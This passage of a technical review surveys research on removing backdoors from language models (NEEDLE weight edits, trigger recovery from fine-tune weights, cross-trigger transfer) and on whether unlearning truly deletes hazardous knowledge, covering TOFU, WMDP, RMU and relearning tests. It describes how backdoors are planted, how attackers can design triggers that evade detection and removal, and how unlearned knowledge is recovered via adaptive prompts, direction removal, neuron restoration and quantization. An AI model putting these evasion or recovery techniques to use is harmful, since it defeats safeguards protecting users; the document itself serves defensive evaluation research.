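The way the measure works also makes some correlation likely. The activations at the end of the trigger determine what the model writes next. If a run happens to disable the French trigger, those activations must have moved away from the state that produces French, as they do in a direct removal. A low distance may therefore be a sign that the backdoor has stopped working rather than the reason it stopped. The measure also ignores the direction of each shift, so two runs that moved a component equally far in opposite directions would count as identical.

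Finally, computing the distance requires the trigger for $b$ and a run that removes it. A developer who had both would not need to predict whether another repair would carry over to $b$.

### Did the models just learn to ignore rare words?

All eight triggers were three uncommon words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu", in the middle of ordinary English. Bouger and colleagues warn that a removal run may partly teach the model to ignore any sequence of this kind. If so, a trigger with a different length, form or position might survive.

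The shared form can't be the whole explanation, because the Bob and Alice triggers had the same form and survived, but it could still have contributed to the other results. Running the removal procedure with three rare words that had never triggered anything could test this. If that also disabled the French trigger, the model would only have learned to ignore strange words. The clean-text control doesn't test this because it contained no inserted words.

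Bouger and colleagues ran one experiment with triggers of different forms, in which they replaced the three words for positive sentiment with a row of ten owl emoji and left the French trigger as it was. Removing the emoji trigger noticeably weakened the French one, but removing the French trigger had little effect on the emoji one. Triggers therefore don't always need to share a form for the removal of one to weaken the other. However, this was one pair of triggers in one model, and they say that a more closely linked pair, such as French and a letter-case trigger, might have shown more transfer.

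On Llama-3.1-8B, transfer to the other backdoors was greater when triggered pages made up a larger share of the removal data and when the learning rate was higher. Bouger and colleagues describe no clean-text control at the higher learning rates, so some of the increase at those rates may be ordinary forgetting.

### Removing a backdoor's direction from the weights

A developer who knows the trigger can also compute an edit without training. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) present one such method, NEEDLE, in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*. Its backdoor direction $b$ is usually the mean difference in activations between the model's replies to 100 prompts with the trigger and its replies to the same prompts without it.

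Orthogonalizing the weights against $b$ works well on the backdoor itself. It lowered the ASR from 100% to 5.5% in a version of Google's open model Gemma-3-4B that insulted the user when the trigger appeared. But the rate of harmful replies to dangerous requests rose by 14 points, because $b$ overlapped with directions the model uses to refuse.

NEEDLE therefore protects a four-dimensional *refusal subspace*. Its first direction is the average difference between refusals and compliant answers to harmful requests. The other three capture the largest variations in that difference from one pair of answers to another. Let the columns of $R$ be these four directions, at right angles to each other and of length 1. The edit is

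$$u = (I - RR^\top)\,b, \qquad W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\lVert u\rVert^2}.$$

Since $b^\top u = \lVert u\rVert^2$, the edited matrix satisfies $b^\top W' = 0$ and writes nothing along the backdoor direction. Since $R^\top u = 0$, it also satisfies $R^\top W' = R^\top W$ and writes the same amount along every refusal direction as before. The weight change is larger when $b$ overlaps more with the refusal subspace. If the cosine between them is 0.8, then $\lVert u\rVert = 0.6$, and the change is about 1.7 times as large as in plain orthogonalization. NEEDLE applies the edit to layers 12 to 34 in order. At each layer, it also fits a small correction for the changes that earlier edits caused in the refusal components.

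Kim and colleagues planted a single backdoor in each model. It made the model produce an insult, give a stock refusal to harmless requests, or insert a secret key into code. The trigger was either the word "BadMagic" or a line giving the current year. The table compares NEEDLE with two kinds of fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instructions, one with the instructions unchanged and one with the trigger inserted into each. It shows the attack success rate (ASR) remaining after repair, in percent, for Gemma-3-4B and then Qwen3-4B. Before repair, every rate was at least 97.5%.

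| Behavior and trigger | Fine-tuning, no trigger | Fine-tuning with trigger | NEEDLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult, "BadMagic" | 22.5 / 3.5 | 0.0 / 1.0 | 3.0 / 2.0 |
| Insult, year | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.5 / 1.0 |
| Refusal, "BadMagic" | 100.0 / 92.0 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.0 / 11.5 |
| Refusal, year | 100.0 / 99.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 6.5 / 15.5 |
| Secret key, "BadMagic" | 98.0 / 98.5 | 84.0 / 85.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
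| Secret key, year | 95.0 / 99.0 | 91.5 / 90.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

On average, NEEDLE lowered the ASR from 99.5% to 1.67% on Gemma and from 99.08% to 5.00% on Qwen. It did worst on the stock refusal, where the planted behavior is what the method is meant to preserve. Fine-tuning with the trigger did better there, but it also made the models answer more harmful requests. NEEDLE had the same side effect to some extent, with harmful replies rising from 6.8% to 15.9% on the Gemma model that refused prompts containing "BadMagic".

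The first column shows that fine-tuning sometimes removes a backdoor without targeting its trigger. Fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples removed the year-triggered insult in both models but hardly affected the secret-key backdoors. Any claim that repairing one backdoor disabled another therefore needs a control that tests how ordinary fine-tuning affects the second backdoor.

Much of the secret-key backdoor survived fine-tuning with the trigger, probably because the fine-tuning data rarely activated it. Kim and colleagues had trained this backdoor to appear only when the prompt contained the trigger and also asked for code, but the fine-tuning data put the trigger into general instructions, most of which did not ask for code. They used coding prompts for NEEDLE, so the two methods did not have equally suitable data.

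Kim and colleagues tested each edit only on the trigger used to build it. "BadMagic" could appear anywhere in a prompt, so the tests cover changes of position, but neither the main experiments nor the appendices test a misspelled trigger, a different year, a translation or a second trigger. In additional experiments with a larger Gemma model and backdoors planted by full fine-tuning, the attack success rate also fell from 100% to 5% or less. They list relearning as future work.

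The edit might also stop a different trigger that leads to the same insult, if the backdoor direction mostly represents what the model is about to write. There is some evidence that it does. Many of the words decoded from the backdoor directions appeared in the planted reply or were close to it in meaning, such as "stupid" and "idiot" for the insult and "KEY" and "SECRET" for the secret key, though fragments of the trigger, such as "MAGIC", appeared as well. The direction also has to be computed from the whole reply. On Gemma, a direction computed at the last token of the prompt left the ASR at 100%.

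### Finding the trigger first

NEEDLE assumes the trigger is already known. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) shows that in small models, the weights can reveal it. The test models answered questions about capital cities correctly, but agreed with the user's wrong suggestion when the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:".

The method compares the suspect model with a trusted fine-tune of the same base model and never runs the suspect. Let $\Delta W$ be the difference between the two models in a matrix that receives a layer's input, and let $x_k$ be the typical input that token $k$ produces there, measured on the base model. If fine-tuning taught the model to watch for token $k$, then $\lVert\Delta W x_k\rVert$ should be unusually large. Ranking tokens by this number alone works poorly, because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever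 the task. The scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore converts each score $\sigma(k)$, the average of $\lVert\Delta W x_k\rVert$ over a layer's input matrices, into

$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)},$$

where $\mu(k)$ and $s(k)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the same token's score among clean fine-tunes. The highest-scoring word or word fragment, taken over the early layers, is the guess. For "Quartz ledger:", it was "ledger". Khilar fixed the procedure in advance and then tested it on 14 ordinary backdoors in two models, and each time the guess was part of the real trigger.

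However, an attacker who knows the method can defeat it. When Khilar added a penalty on the trigger's score while training the backdoor into the model, the method failed on both designs tested, and the backdoor still worked every time. The main tests all used models with 0.5 billion weights or fewer.

Khilar also used the recovered token to repair 17 models from the development phase. A rank-one edit projected the token's direction out of the first six layers, which reduced the average attack success rate from 100% to 14%, whereas one epoch of clean fine-tuning left it at 99%. In one model, the scan picked "capital", a word from the questions. The reported averages imply that this edit left the backdoor intact and ruined the model's ordinary answers.

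On six backdoors, deleting the recovered token from the prompt worked about as well as the edit: the average attack success rate was 5% with deletion and 10% with the edit. This suggests that the edit mostly stops the model from responding to one word. If so, it would also disable another trigger that depended on that word, but there is no reason to expect it to affect a trigger made of different words. Khilar did not test this, because each model had only one trigger.

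Edits based on a random token also lowered the attack success rate, to 65% on average, and raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) by 23%. A partial drop in the attack success rate can therefore come from general damage to the model.

Other attempts to find unknown triggers have had mixed results. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad behavior to a trigger with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. The benchmark paper *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* reports that some techniques can flag a poisoned model, but none reliably brings out the backdoor itself.

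*Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether activation steering could switch off backdoors without using their triggers, in 16 models of up to 8 billion weights. The steering direction was built from six general questions that Anthropic had used to detect sleeper agents. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions, and no single setting switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models. There is little reason to expect a weight edit along this direction to do better. Steering along a direction built from the trigger worked better. Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss damage to a model's written answers, and Bouger and colleagues used only multiple-choice benchmarks to check for side effects.

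### When a repair reaches a second trigger

To act on a trigger, a model has to recognize it and then produce the behavior. These experiments suggest that how many triggers a repair disables depends on which of these two steps it changes. Khilar's edit changes recognition, so it should be about as narrow as a filter that deletes one word.

A repair that targets the behavior can work without knowledge of the trigger. Khilar also tried subtracting a general sycophancy vector from the weights, which lowered the average ASR to 3% but reduced accuracy on ordinary questions from 87% to 67%. At half strength, accuracy was 82%, but the backdoor still worked 55% of the time. The behavior shares weights with the model's other abilities, much as the insult direction in Gemma overlapped with refusal.

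Bouger and colleagues used data about a single trigger in each removal run, yet the effects on other triggers depended partly on the behavior those triggers produced. Removing the French trigger strongly affected the German one, and vice versa, as one would expect if they share the machinery for choosing a language. The link between language and letter case is harder to explain. They may share components because both change the form of the text and not its subject, but nobody has shown that they do.

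None of these experiments tested whether removing one trigger disables a second trigger for the same behavior, which is the case that would worry a developer most. In the study by Bouger and colleagues, each of the eight triggers set off a different behavior, and the models of Kim and colleagues and of Khilar had one trigger each. A simple extension of any of these studies would be to plant two triggers for the same insult and remove only one.

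Bouger and colleagues propose using this transfer as a defense. A developer would plant some backdoors and then remove them, hoping to also disable any that an attacker had planted. The closest thing to a test is the Gaperon result, where removing the lowercase trigger they had added themselves weakened language triggers that were already in the model. But a developer can't check whether the removal also disabled an unknown backdoor. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could design a backdoor whose removal requires quite different changes from the usual ones. Using a fixed sentence as the trigger might be enough to evade the defense, since backdoors of that kind kept working after the removal of backdoors from every other class.

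## Does unlearning delete knowledge or block the route to it?

A backdoor ties one behavior to one trigger, so a developer who knows the trigger can test that link directly. Knowledge can be drawn on by many kinds of prompt. For example, a model that knows how to exploit a software flaw can use that knowledge in a quiz answer, a coding task or a story, but a forget set contains examples of only some of these uses. Developers usually check unlearning by asking plain questions about the forgotten material. They can check further, without retraining the model, by changing the questions or examining the model's intermediate computations.

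### What the training objectives ask for

*Gradient ascent* is the forget half of the gradient-difference objective described earlier. Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability the model gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, and let $D_f$ be the forget set. Gradient ascent minimizes

$$L_{\mathrm{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

which makes the listed answers less and less likely. There is no retain term, and no floor either, since the logarithm can fall forever. The push doesn't weaken as the model forgets. For a token with probability $p$, the gradient with respect to that token's own score (before the model converts scores into probabilities) is $1-p$, so the push is strongest when the token is already very unlikely. Long runs therefore tend to wreck the model's other abilities.

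*Negative preference optimization* (NPO) adds a brake. It compares the model with a frozen copy from before unlearning, through the ratio $r = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$, and minimizes

$$L_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\,\log\big(1 + r^{\beta}\big).$$

This loss can't fall below zero. Differentiating it gives the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

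$$\nabla L_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{2r^\beta}{1+r^\beta}\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

At the start of training, $r = 1$ and the weight is 1. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and each token of a 20-token answer has become ten times less likely. Then $r = 10^{-20}$, $r^\beta = 0.01$ and the weight is about 0.02, so training does little to lower that answer's probability further. Developers usually add ordinary training on the retain set. Two variants are SimNPO, which drops the frozen copy, and AltPO, which also rewards plausible alternative answers.

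*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) ignores the answers and acts on the residual stream after one chosen layer. Let $h_\theta(x,t)$ be that vector at token $t$ of text $x$, $h_0(x,t)$ the same vector in the original model, $u$ a fixed random direction of length 1 and $c$ a large constant. RMU minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f,\,t}\,\lVert h_\theta(x,t) - c\,u\rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r,\,t}\,\lVert h_\theta(x,t) - h_0(x,t)\rVert^2 .$$

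The first term pushes the vector toward the same meaningless value at every token of forget-set text. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, keeps the vector at its original value on the retain set $D_r$. Training changes only a few layers, ending with the chosen one.

Gradient ascent and NPO make particular strings improbable, and RMU scrambles the model's internal state while it processes particular texts. None of these objectives directly measures whether the model still contains the knowledge. Deleting the facts is one way to achieve a low loss, but a change that leaves them in place and interferes with their use can achieve an equally low loss.

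### TOFU and WMDP

TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) consists of invented biographies of 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers first fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs, then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Nobody has written about these people anywhere else, so researchers can train a reference model on only the retained authors and know it has never seen the rest.

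TOFU's main score, *Forget Quality*, uses that reference. For each question it computes a *truth ratio*,

$$R = \frac{\text{average of } P(\text{wrong answer} \mid q)^{1/\text{length}}}{P(\text{reworded right answer} \mid q)^{1/\text{length}}},$$

and then applies a statistical test to see whether the ratios from the unlearned model and the reference model could come from the same distribution. Forget Quality is the test's p-value, so a score near 1 means that the test detected no difference. That is easier to achieve with few questions, and the 1% set has only 40. The score also depends on the probabilities of fixed answers to plainly worded questions, so a model can do well on it and still write out the right answer when someone asks differently.

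WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) measures real hazardous knowledge with 3,668 four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) describes its separate forget and retain texts for biology and cybersecurity. Developers train on the texts and test on the questions, so even the standard test requires some generalization. But there is no matching model that never read about cybersecurity to use as a baseline, so researchers usually compare the score with the 25% expected from guessing, which is only a rough substitute.

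### Changing the questions

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested how well TOFU scores predict an unlearned model's resistance to determined questioning. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all 200 TOFU authors and applied six unlearning methods. Two of the methods work through the prompt and leave the weights unchanged. The team did not attack these two because their Forget Quality scores fell to 0.006 or less when 20 authors had to be forgotten.

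The other four methods change the weights, and the team attacked the versions of the model that had unlearned two authors. A second model, which had no TOFU training, wrote prompts in eight styles and rewrote and retried any that failed. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much of the reference answer it revealed, and a score above 0.2 counted as a successful attack. The table gives Forget Quality, the average attack success rate across all eight styles, and the rates for four of those styles, with success rates in percent.

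| Method | Forget Quality | Average | Direct request | Appeal to authority | Multiple choice | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8 | 77.5 | 82.5 | 47.5 | 72.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7 | 80.0 | 82.5 | 50.0 | 77.5 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3 | 80.0 | 90.0 | 45.0 | 75.0 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3 | 82.5 | 87.5 | 70.0 | 95.0 |

Without unlearning, the average rate was 87.5%. NPO, the most effective method, lowered the rate by only 14.7 points. The attacks were simple. One was a direct request for the model to answer from its training data and give the full facts.

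Some recovered answers are hard to explain unless the model still held the information. After unlearning with NPO, one prompt led the model to repeat, word for word, a sentence about how Nikolai Abilov's writing drew on his father's artistic skills and his mother's sociological expertise. After AltPO, the model still reported that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti had won the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize.

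Other successes are less convincing. The team's main example is a SimNPO model that correctly gave Al-Kuwaiti's birthplace as Kuwait City, which is easy to guess from the name. In another case, the model gave the jobs of the author's parents as architect and journalist instead of florist and game developer, yet the judge scored the answer 0.739. One of the researchers checked ten answers by hand and disagreed with the automatic verdict on three, two of which were wrong answers counted as leaks.

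Gupta and colleagues also support the judge by citing its 0.924 correlation with ROUGE-L, a measure based on the longest sequence of words two texts share in the same order. But ROUGE-L has the same weakness. The wrong answer about the parents contains 11 of the reference answer's 14 words in order, because most of the sentence restates the question.

Retrying makes such errors more likely. If a wrong answer crossed the threshold one time in five (an invented figure), five independent attempts would produce at least one false success 67% of the time. Gupta and colleagues also don't report a success rate for a model trained only on the retained authors, so it is unclear how much of the 72.8% comes from memory.

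The threshold may matter most for RMU, which has the worst result. All three RMU answers in the hand-checked sample scored between 0.189 and 0.214, close to the cutoff. In two of them, the model described Abilov as an expert on the programming language C#, which has nothing to do with the invented biography, yet one of the two counted as a leak.

Some evidence suggests that guessing doesn't explain all the successes. If they came mainly from questions that were easy to guess, the same questions should leak under every unlearning method. But across 320 matched pairs of question and attack style, the leakage scores of different methods correlated only weakly, from −0.02 to 0.29. A noisy judge would also produce low correlations, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

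Translation recovered much less. The team translated the 40 questions into seven languages, and only 2.95% of the answers counted as leaks. German had the highest rate, 10%, while Arabic, Hindi and Japanese had no leaks. These low rates may not show that unlearning carries over across languages, because for this test the team used ROUGE-L alone, with a cutoff of 0.3, and describes translating the questions but not the answers. A correct answer in Japanese script would share almost no words with an English reference. A fair test would put the same translated questions to the model before unlearning.

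A model may also answer a changed question correctly by inference. *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, a 2025 paper with the same main title as one cited earlier, reports that a model can use related facts it retains to infer one that unlearning seemed to have erased, even when its confidence in those related facts is low.

### Scoring whole answers instead of letters

WMDP questions are usually multiple choice, with options A to D, so unlearning can lower the score without removing any knowledge, by damaging the model's ability to match the right answer to its letter. A model that always chose A would score about 25% on a balanced test, however much knowledge it retained.

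Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined publicly released models that had been trained by various methods to forget WMDP's cybersecurity material. They concluded that most of the methods they tested "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it". The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* that the researchers removed the letters from the multiple-choice answers and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of each answer. In 14 of 23 unlearned models, the right answer still ranked first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning. In the usual format with letters, some of the 23 scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing.

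The count of 14 depends on what "most" means. It would exclude a model that ranked the right answer first on 49% of those questions, though guessing would give only 25%. But a model with no training in cybersecurity might also do better than 25%, because the wording of a right answer can make it more probable than the other options even without knowledge of the subject. Choosing questions that the model once got right makes this more likely, since questions with such wording will be overrepresented among them.

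The two benchmarks also differ in what probabilities reveal. On TOFU, the probabilities of fixed answers suggested that the models had forgotten, but facts reappeared when the models wrote freely. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, scores based on the answer letters suggested forgetting, but the probabilities of the full answers contradicted them. No scoring method is the strictest in every case, so agreement between several is better evidence than a very good result on one.

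### A disturbance set off by the topic

Changing the format shows that some knowledge remains, but not how the model fails to use it. To find out how, Shone and Dunlap looked at individual MLP neurons. Each neuron computes one number from its input, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the residual stream. Comparing a neuron before and after unlearning shows whether it now fires more strongly, and what it adds when it does.

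Unlearning that generalizes has been described as working through mechanisms similar to a backdoor. When the model reads cybersecurity text, which acts as the trigger, something in the network disturbs the rest of the computation. Developers cause this confusion deliberately. According to 凤凰网, the methods that looked most successful on the letter test worked this way. The comparison suggests that such a repair might fail when a request describes the same technical step without the usual vocabulary, because the disturbance can only protect against questions that the model recognizes as being about cybersecurity.

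RMU's training objective rewards almost exactly this mechanism. In a 2024 research note, *Unlearning via RMU Is Mostly Shallow*, Arditi and Chughtai had already found that RMU adds a lot of noise to the residual stream when the model reads hazardous text. Removing the noise made the model coherent again on hazardous topics and restored much of its knowledge, but not all.

The formula helps explain why the recovery was partial. Suppose the vector after the chosen layer is $h = c\,u + e$, where $e$ is at right angles to $u$ and is whatever remains of the normal state. Subtracting the part along $u$ leaves $e$. If training had reached zero loss on the forget set, $e$ would be zero, and later layers would receive no information about the text's content. In practice $e$ isn't zero, and how much an attacker recovers depends on how small training has made it. Even a perfect block wouldn't remove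 anything stored in later layers, because RMU never changes them.

Shone and Dunlap found that two other unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT, shift the model's internal state on cybersecurity questions along one main direction. When they removed that direction, the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%, according to 凤凰网. This is the study's strongest evidence that the facts survived. The direction is a single list of a few thousand numbers that applies to every question alike, so the answers to hundreds of different questions can't be stored in it and must already have been in the weights. With both methods, the share was below 50% before the direction was removed, so the count of 14 models probably leaves out some that still had most of the knowledge.

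*probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* tried to recover WMDP biology answers by removing the direction associated with refusal, in case the unlearned models retained the knowledge but refused to answer. In the only model that allowed a proper test, a variant of RMU called ILU-RMU, accuracy did not recover, and the 95% confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points. Removing control directions made no difference either.

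The other models in that experiment gave no clear result. Removing the direction only partly reduced refusals in the model trained with plain RMU. The IDK-AP model had no refusals to remove because it no longer refused any harmful requests, although the original Llama model had refused 98% of them. Models trained with gradient difference and NPO were too damaged to interpret.

The null result shows that refusal does not explain ILU-RMU's lower accuracy. It doesn't test whether noise does, because the refusal direction and RMU's noise direction are different vectors, and removing one may leave the other in place. Someone would have to remove the noise from the same model to find out whether its knowledge of biology survived.

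### Blocking the answer near the output

According to 凤凰网, gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR (a method designed to survive later fine-tuning) work differently. The model seems to arrive at the answer partway through its layers and then suppress it shortly before the output. Training produces this suppression by raising the activation of neurons that were already active on all kinds of text to between 3 and 50 times its former level, and to hundreds of times for TAR.

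This fits the unlearning objectives, since gradient ascent and NPO penalize only the final probability of a string, and a change near the output is enough to lower it. Similarly, Patil and colleagues found that after a fact edit, the deleted answer could often still be read from the model's middle layers.

In several of the unlearned models, the researchers restored a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning, and some of the suppressed answers ranked first again. This is weaker evidence that the knowledge survived unlearning than removing a direction provides, because restoring neurons puts back part of the original model. If those neurons had stored the facts, restoring them would bring back deleted knowledge rather than reveal hidden knowledge.

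The companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), makes that reading less likely. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. For 15 of the 18 facts they tested, the number was between 44 and 273, according to 凤凰网. A few dozen neurons would therefore be too few to store many separate answers, though they could easily block many at once.

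The same work shows why real deletion is difficult. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the word "John" both when the question is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Deleting that neuron to remove the hacking fact would weaken the biblical one. To erase only cybersecurity knowledge, a developer would have to separate many such shared parts, whereas blocking it only requires detecting the topic.

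Researchers have also undone blocks without a copy of the original weights. LUNAR retrains one MLP matrix so that the model answers "I don't know" to questions about the forgotten material. *red teaming llm unlearning* describes reversing this by adding a linear shift to the activations, without knowing which layer LUNAR had changed.

### Compression can undo unlearning by accident

Unlearned knowledge can return without an attacker. Developers often store a model's weights at lower precision, called *quantization*, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. *reversing unlearning with compression techniques* cites a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues in which reducing unlearned models to 4 bits per weight restored a substantial fraction of the forgotten knowledge without further training.

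A likely reason is that unlearning moves many weights only slightly, to protect the model's other abilities. At 4-bit precision, each weight can take only 16 values within its group. If neighboring values are 0.1 apart, a weight that unlearning moved from 0.31 to 0.34 rounds to 0.3, as it would have before, and the change disappears. A developer who tests the model at full precision and then releases the compressed version hasn't tested the weights that users receive.

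Quantization also avoids a problem with other recovery tests, because rounding the weights supplies no new facts. Feng, Xu and colleagues show in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some evaluations introduce so much new information that they re-teach the knowledge they are meant to detect. This matters most for tests that train the model further, which Deeb and Roger found can also bring back erased facts. Prompts can have the same problem on a smaller scale. For example, a TOFU question about how Abilov's LGBTQ+ identity influenced his work supplies part of the biography that the model should have lost. Feng and colleagues also found that results vary a great deal between tasks, which is a reason not to infer a general recovery rate from findings about two invented authors or multiple-choice questions on hacking.

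### When a block is enough

Defenders of these methods can reply that most users never touch a model's weights. Someone who uses a model only through a company's website can't remove a direction or reset a neuron. If the goal is to keep such users from getting help with an attack, a block that works on their prompts is enough, even if the knowledge remains in the weights. 凤凰网 writes of fake forgetting but accepts that blocking dangerous answers has value.

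The argument is sound for recovery methods that need access to the model's internals, but it does not cover changed prompts, which any user can send. The TOFU experiment suggests that changed prompts can get past unlearning, though how often they do is uncertain because the scoring was weak and there was no clean model for comparison. The methods that disturb the model's computation look strongest on WMDP, but it is unclear whether they also resist adaptive prompts about real hazardous topics. RMU's poor result on TOFU doesn't settle this, since a method built to recognize a broad subject such as cybersecurity may have more trouble recognizing two invented people among 200.

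If unlearning only blocks access to knowledge, it also has to be compared with other ways of blocking. A company that controls access to a model can train it to refuse or put a filter in front of it, and can update the filter without changing the weights. Unlearning is worthwhile only if it stops requests that those measures miss or does less harm to ordinary use. The harm from unlearning can be large. *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) found that unlearned models gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies in up to 98.7% of its test cases, all of which the original model could answer. That is the worst case, but a repair that responds to a topic will also affect people with a legitimate interest in it, such as a security engineer trying to fix a flaw.

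The reply fails for a model whose weights are public. Anyone can download the model, look for the direction and remove it, and one person who succeeds can share the result. A block is also not enough when the goal is deletion, because the company, its staff and anyone who steals the weights could still recover the information.

Developers who rely on blocking knowledge therefore need tests that match the access an attacker would have, but few such tests exist. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of the field, finds no standard benchmark that tests unlearned models against attackers who can see the weights and adapt to the unlearning method, and no standard framework that reliably distinguishes suppressed knowledge from deleted knowledge.

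## What does relearning show about what was left behind?

A relearning test can reveal knowledge behind a block even if testers don't know where the block is, because gradient descent can find a change that undoes it. But retraining a model on the forgotten facts also teaches it those facts again, so testers need to compare it with a model that never learned them.

Such a model rarely exists for facts from pretraining, because someone would have to train it from scratch on data that leaves those facts out. Deeb and Roger avoid needing one by retraining the unlearned model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on others.

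### Retraining on some facts and testing others

The method needs independent facts, meaning that knowing some doesn't help anyone guess the rest. The year Pac-Man came out, for instance, gives no clue to the year Juan Carlos I became king of Spain. The tester splits the facts at random into a retraining set and a test set, and the developer unlearns both. The tester then fine-tunes the unlearned model on the retraining set and asks it about the test set. The retraining can't have taught the model those answers, so if it now gets them right, they must have remained in the weights after unlearning.

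Suppose each test question has four options and three models get the same retraining. The figures are invented.

| Model | Before retraining | After retraining on other facts | After retraining on the test facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 72% | 98% |
| Unlearned | 27% | 66% | 97% |
| Never learned the facts | 25% | 30% | 96% |

In the second-to-last column, the unlearned model gains 39 points and the model that never learned the facts gains 5, so most of the knowledge remained after unlearning. The last column provides almost no information about what remained, since all three models could learn the answers from the retraining data.

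Deeb and Roger summarize such results as a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{test accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{test accuracy of the original model after retraining}}.$$

In the example, the ratio is 66/72, or 92%. But a model that never learned the facts would still score 30/72, or 42%. Subtracting that model's accuracy from both numbers gives (66 − 30)/(72 − 30), or 86%. On this adjusted scale, 0% means no better than a model that never learned the facts.

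In the real experiment, Deeb and Roger used Llama 3 8B and three sets of facts from pretraining: dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions, and WMDP questions. They kept only 785 of the 3,260 WMDP questions, removing near-duplicates so that retraining on some questions would not reveal the answers to the test questions. Each run retrained the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU, and training on random wrong answers, each tuned so that accuracy on retained knowledge fell by no more than 5%.

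The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on all three sets. Retraining still restored most of the dates when RMU was made so strong that accuracy on retained knowledge fell to 25%, so the need to protect the model's other abilities does not seem to be what limited unlearning.

The learning rate and stopping point were chosen for the highest score on the test questions themselves, which inflates the results slightly. The reported sampling error is at most about 5.5 points. Neither problem is large enough to explain a return to nearly the original accuracy.

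### When retraining did not bring the facts back

The fourth set gave a different result for two of the three unlearning methods. It contained randomly generated names and birth years, which Deeb and Roger first taught the model by fine-tuning. The facts were close to independent, since a model that had never seen any of them scored at most 31.2% on the test set after retraining, and guessing gives 25%. The recovery rate was again high after unlearning with RMU, but below 35% after the other two methods. If the original model scored near 100%, a model with no knowledge of the birth years would have a similar recovery rate, so the test found little sign that these two methods had left any of that knowledge behind.

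An earlier version of the paper reported that retraining did recover these birthdays. A reviewer asked about duplicate names, and a few names did appear more than once with different birth years. Replacing these names reversed the result for the two methods.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which would make the change easier to reverse. They tested only one set of facts planted by fine-tuning, but if they are right, benchmarks like TOFU, which plant facts the same way, make unlearning look more thorough than it is for knowledge from pretraining. The same may be true of model organisms, because researchers also plant their faults by fine-tuning. A repair that removes such a fault might only suppress one that the model acquired in pretraining.

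A low recovery rate would mean little if the test often missed knowledge that was there. To check, Deeb and Roger taught a model birthdays while holding the second half of its layers fixed, until it answered 98% correctly. They then made it unlearn some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, which left the information in the first half intact. They also made the model keep other people's birthdays, so it could not block the whole topic. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

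The test could still miss facts that are suppressed one by one in separate places, since restoring some would not restore the others. It also doesn't work for skills or dispositions such as hint-following, which can't be divided into independent pieces because retraining a model on some examples teaches it to follow hints in general. For repairs to behavior, testers therefore still need a clean copy that gets the same retraining.

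### How related must the retraining data be?

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, had already shown that retraining could bring back answers that were not in the retraining data. They used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, unlearn ten TOFU authors, then retrained it on questions about these authors that left out one book by each. When asked for books by Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, the unlearned model gave the made-up title "Tensor Law". After retraining on questions that mentioned only a different book of his, it correctly named *Le Petit Sultan*. In a similar test, a Llama 2 model that had unlearned the Harry Potter novels produced the name Hermione Granger again after retraining on passages that never mentioned her.

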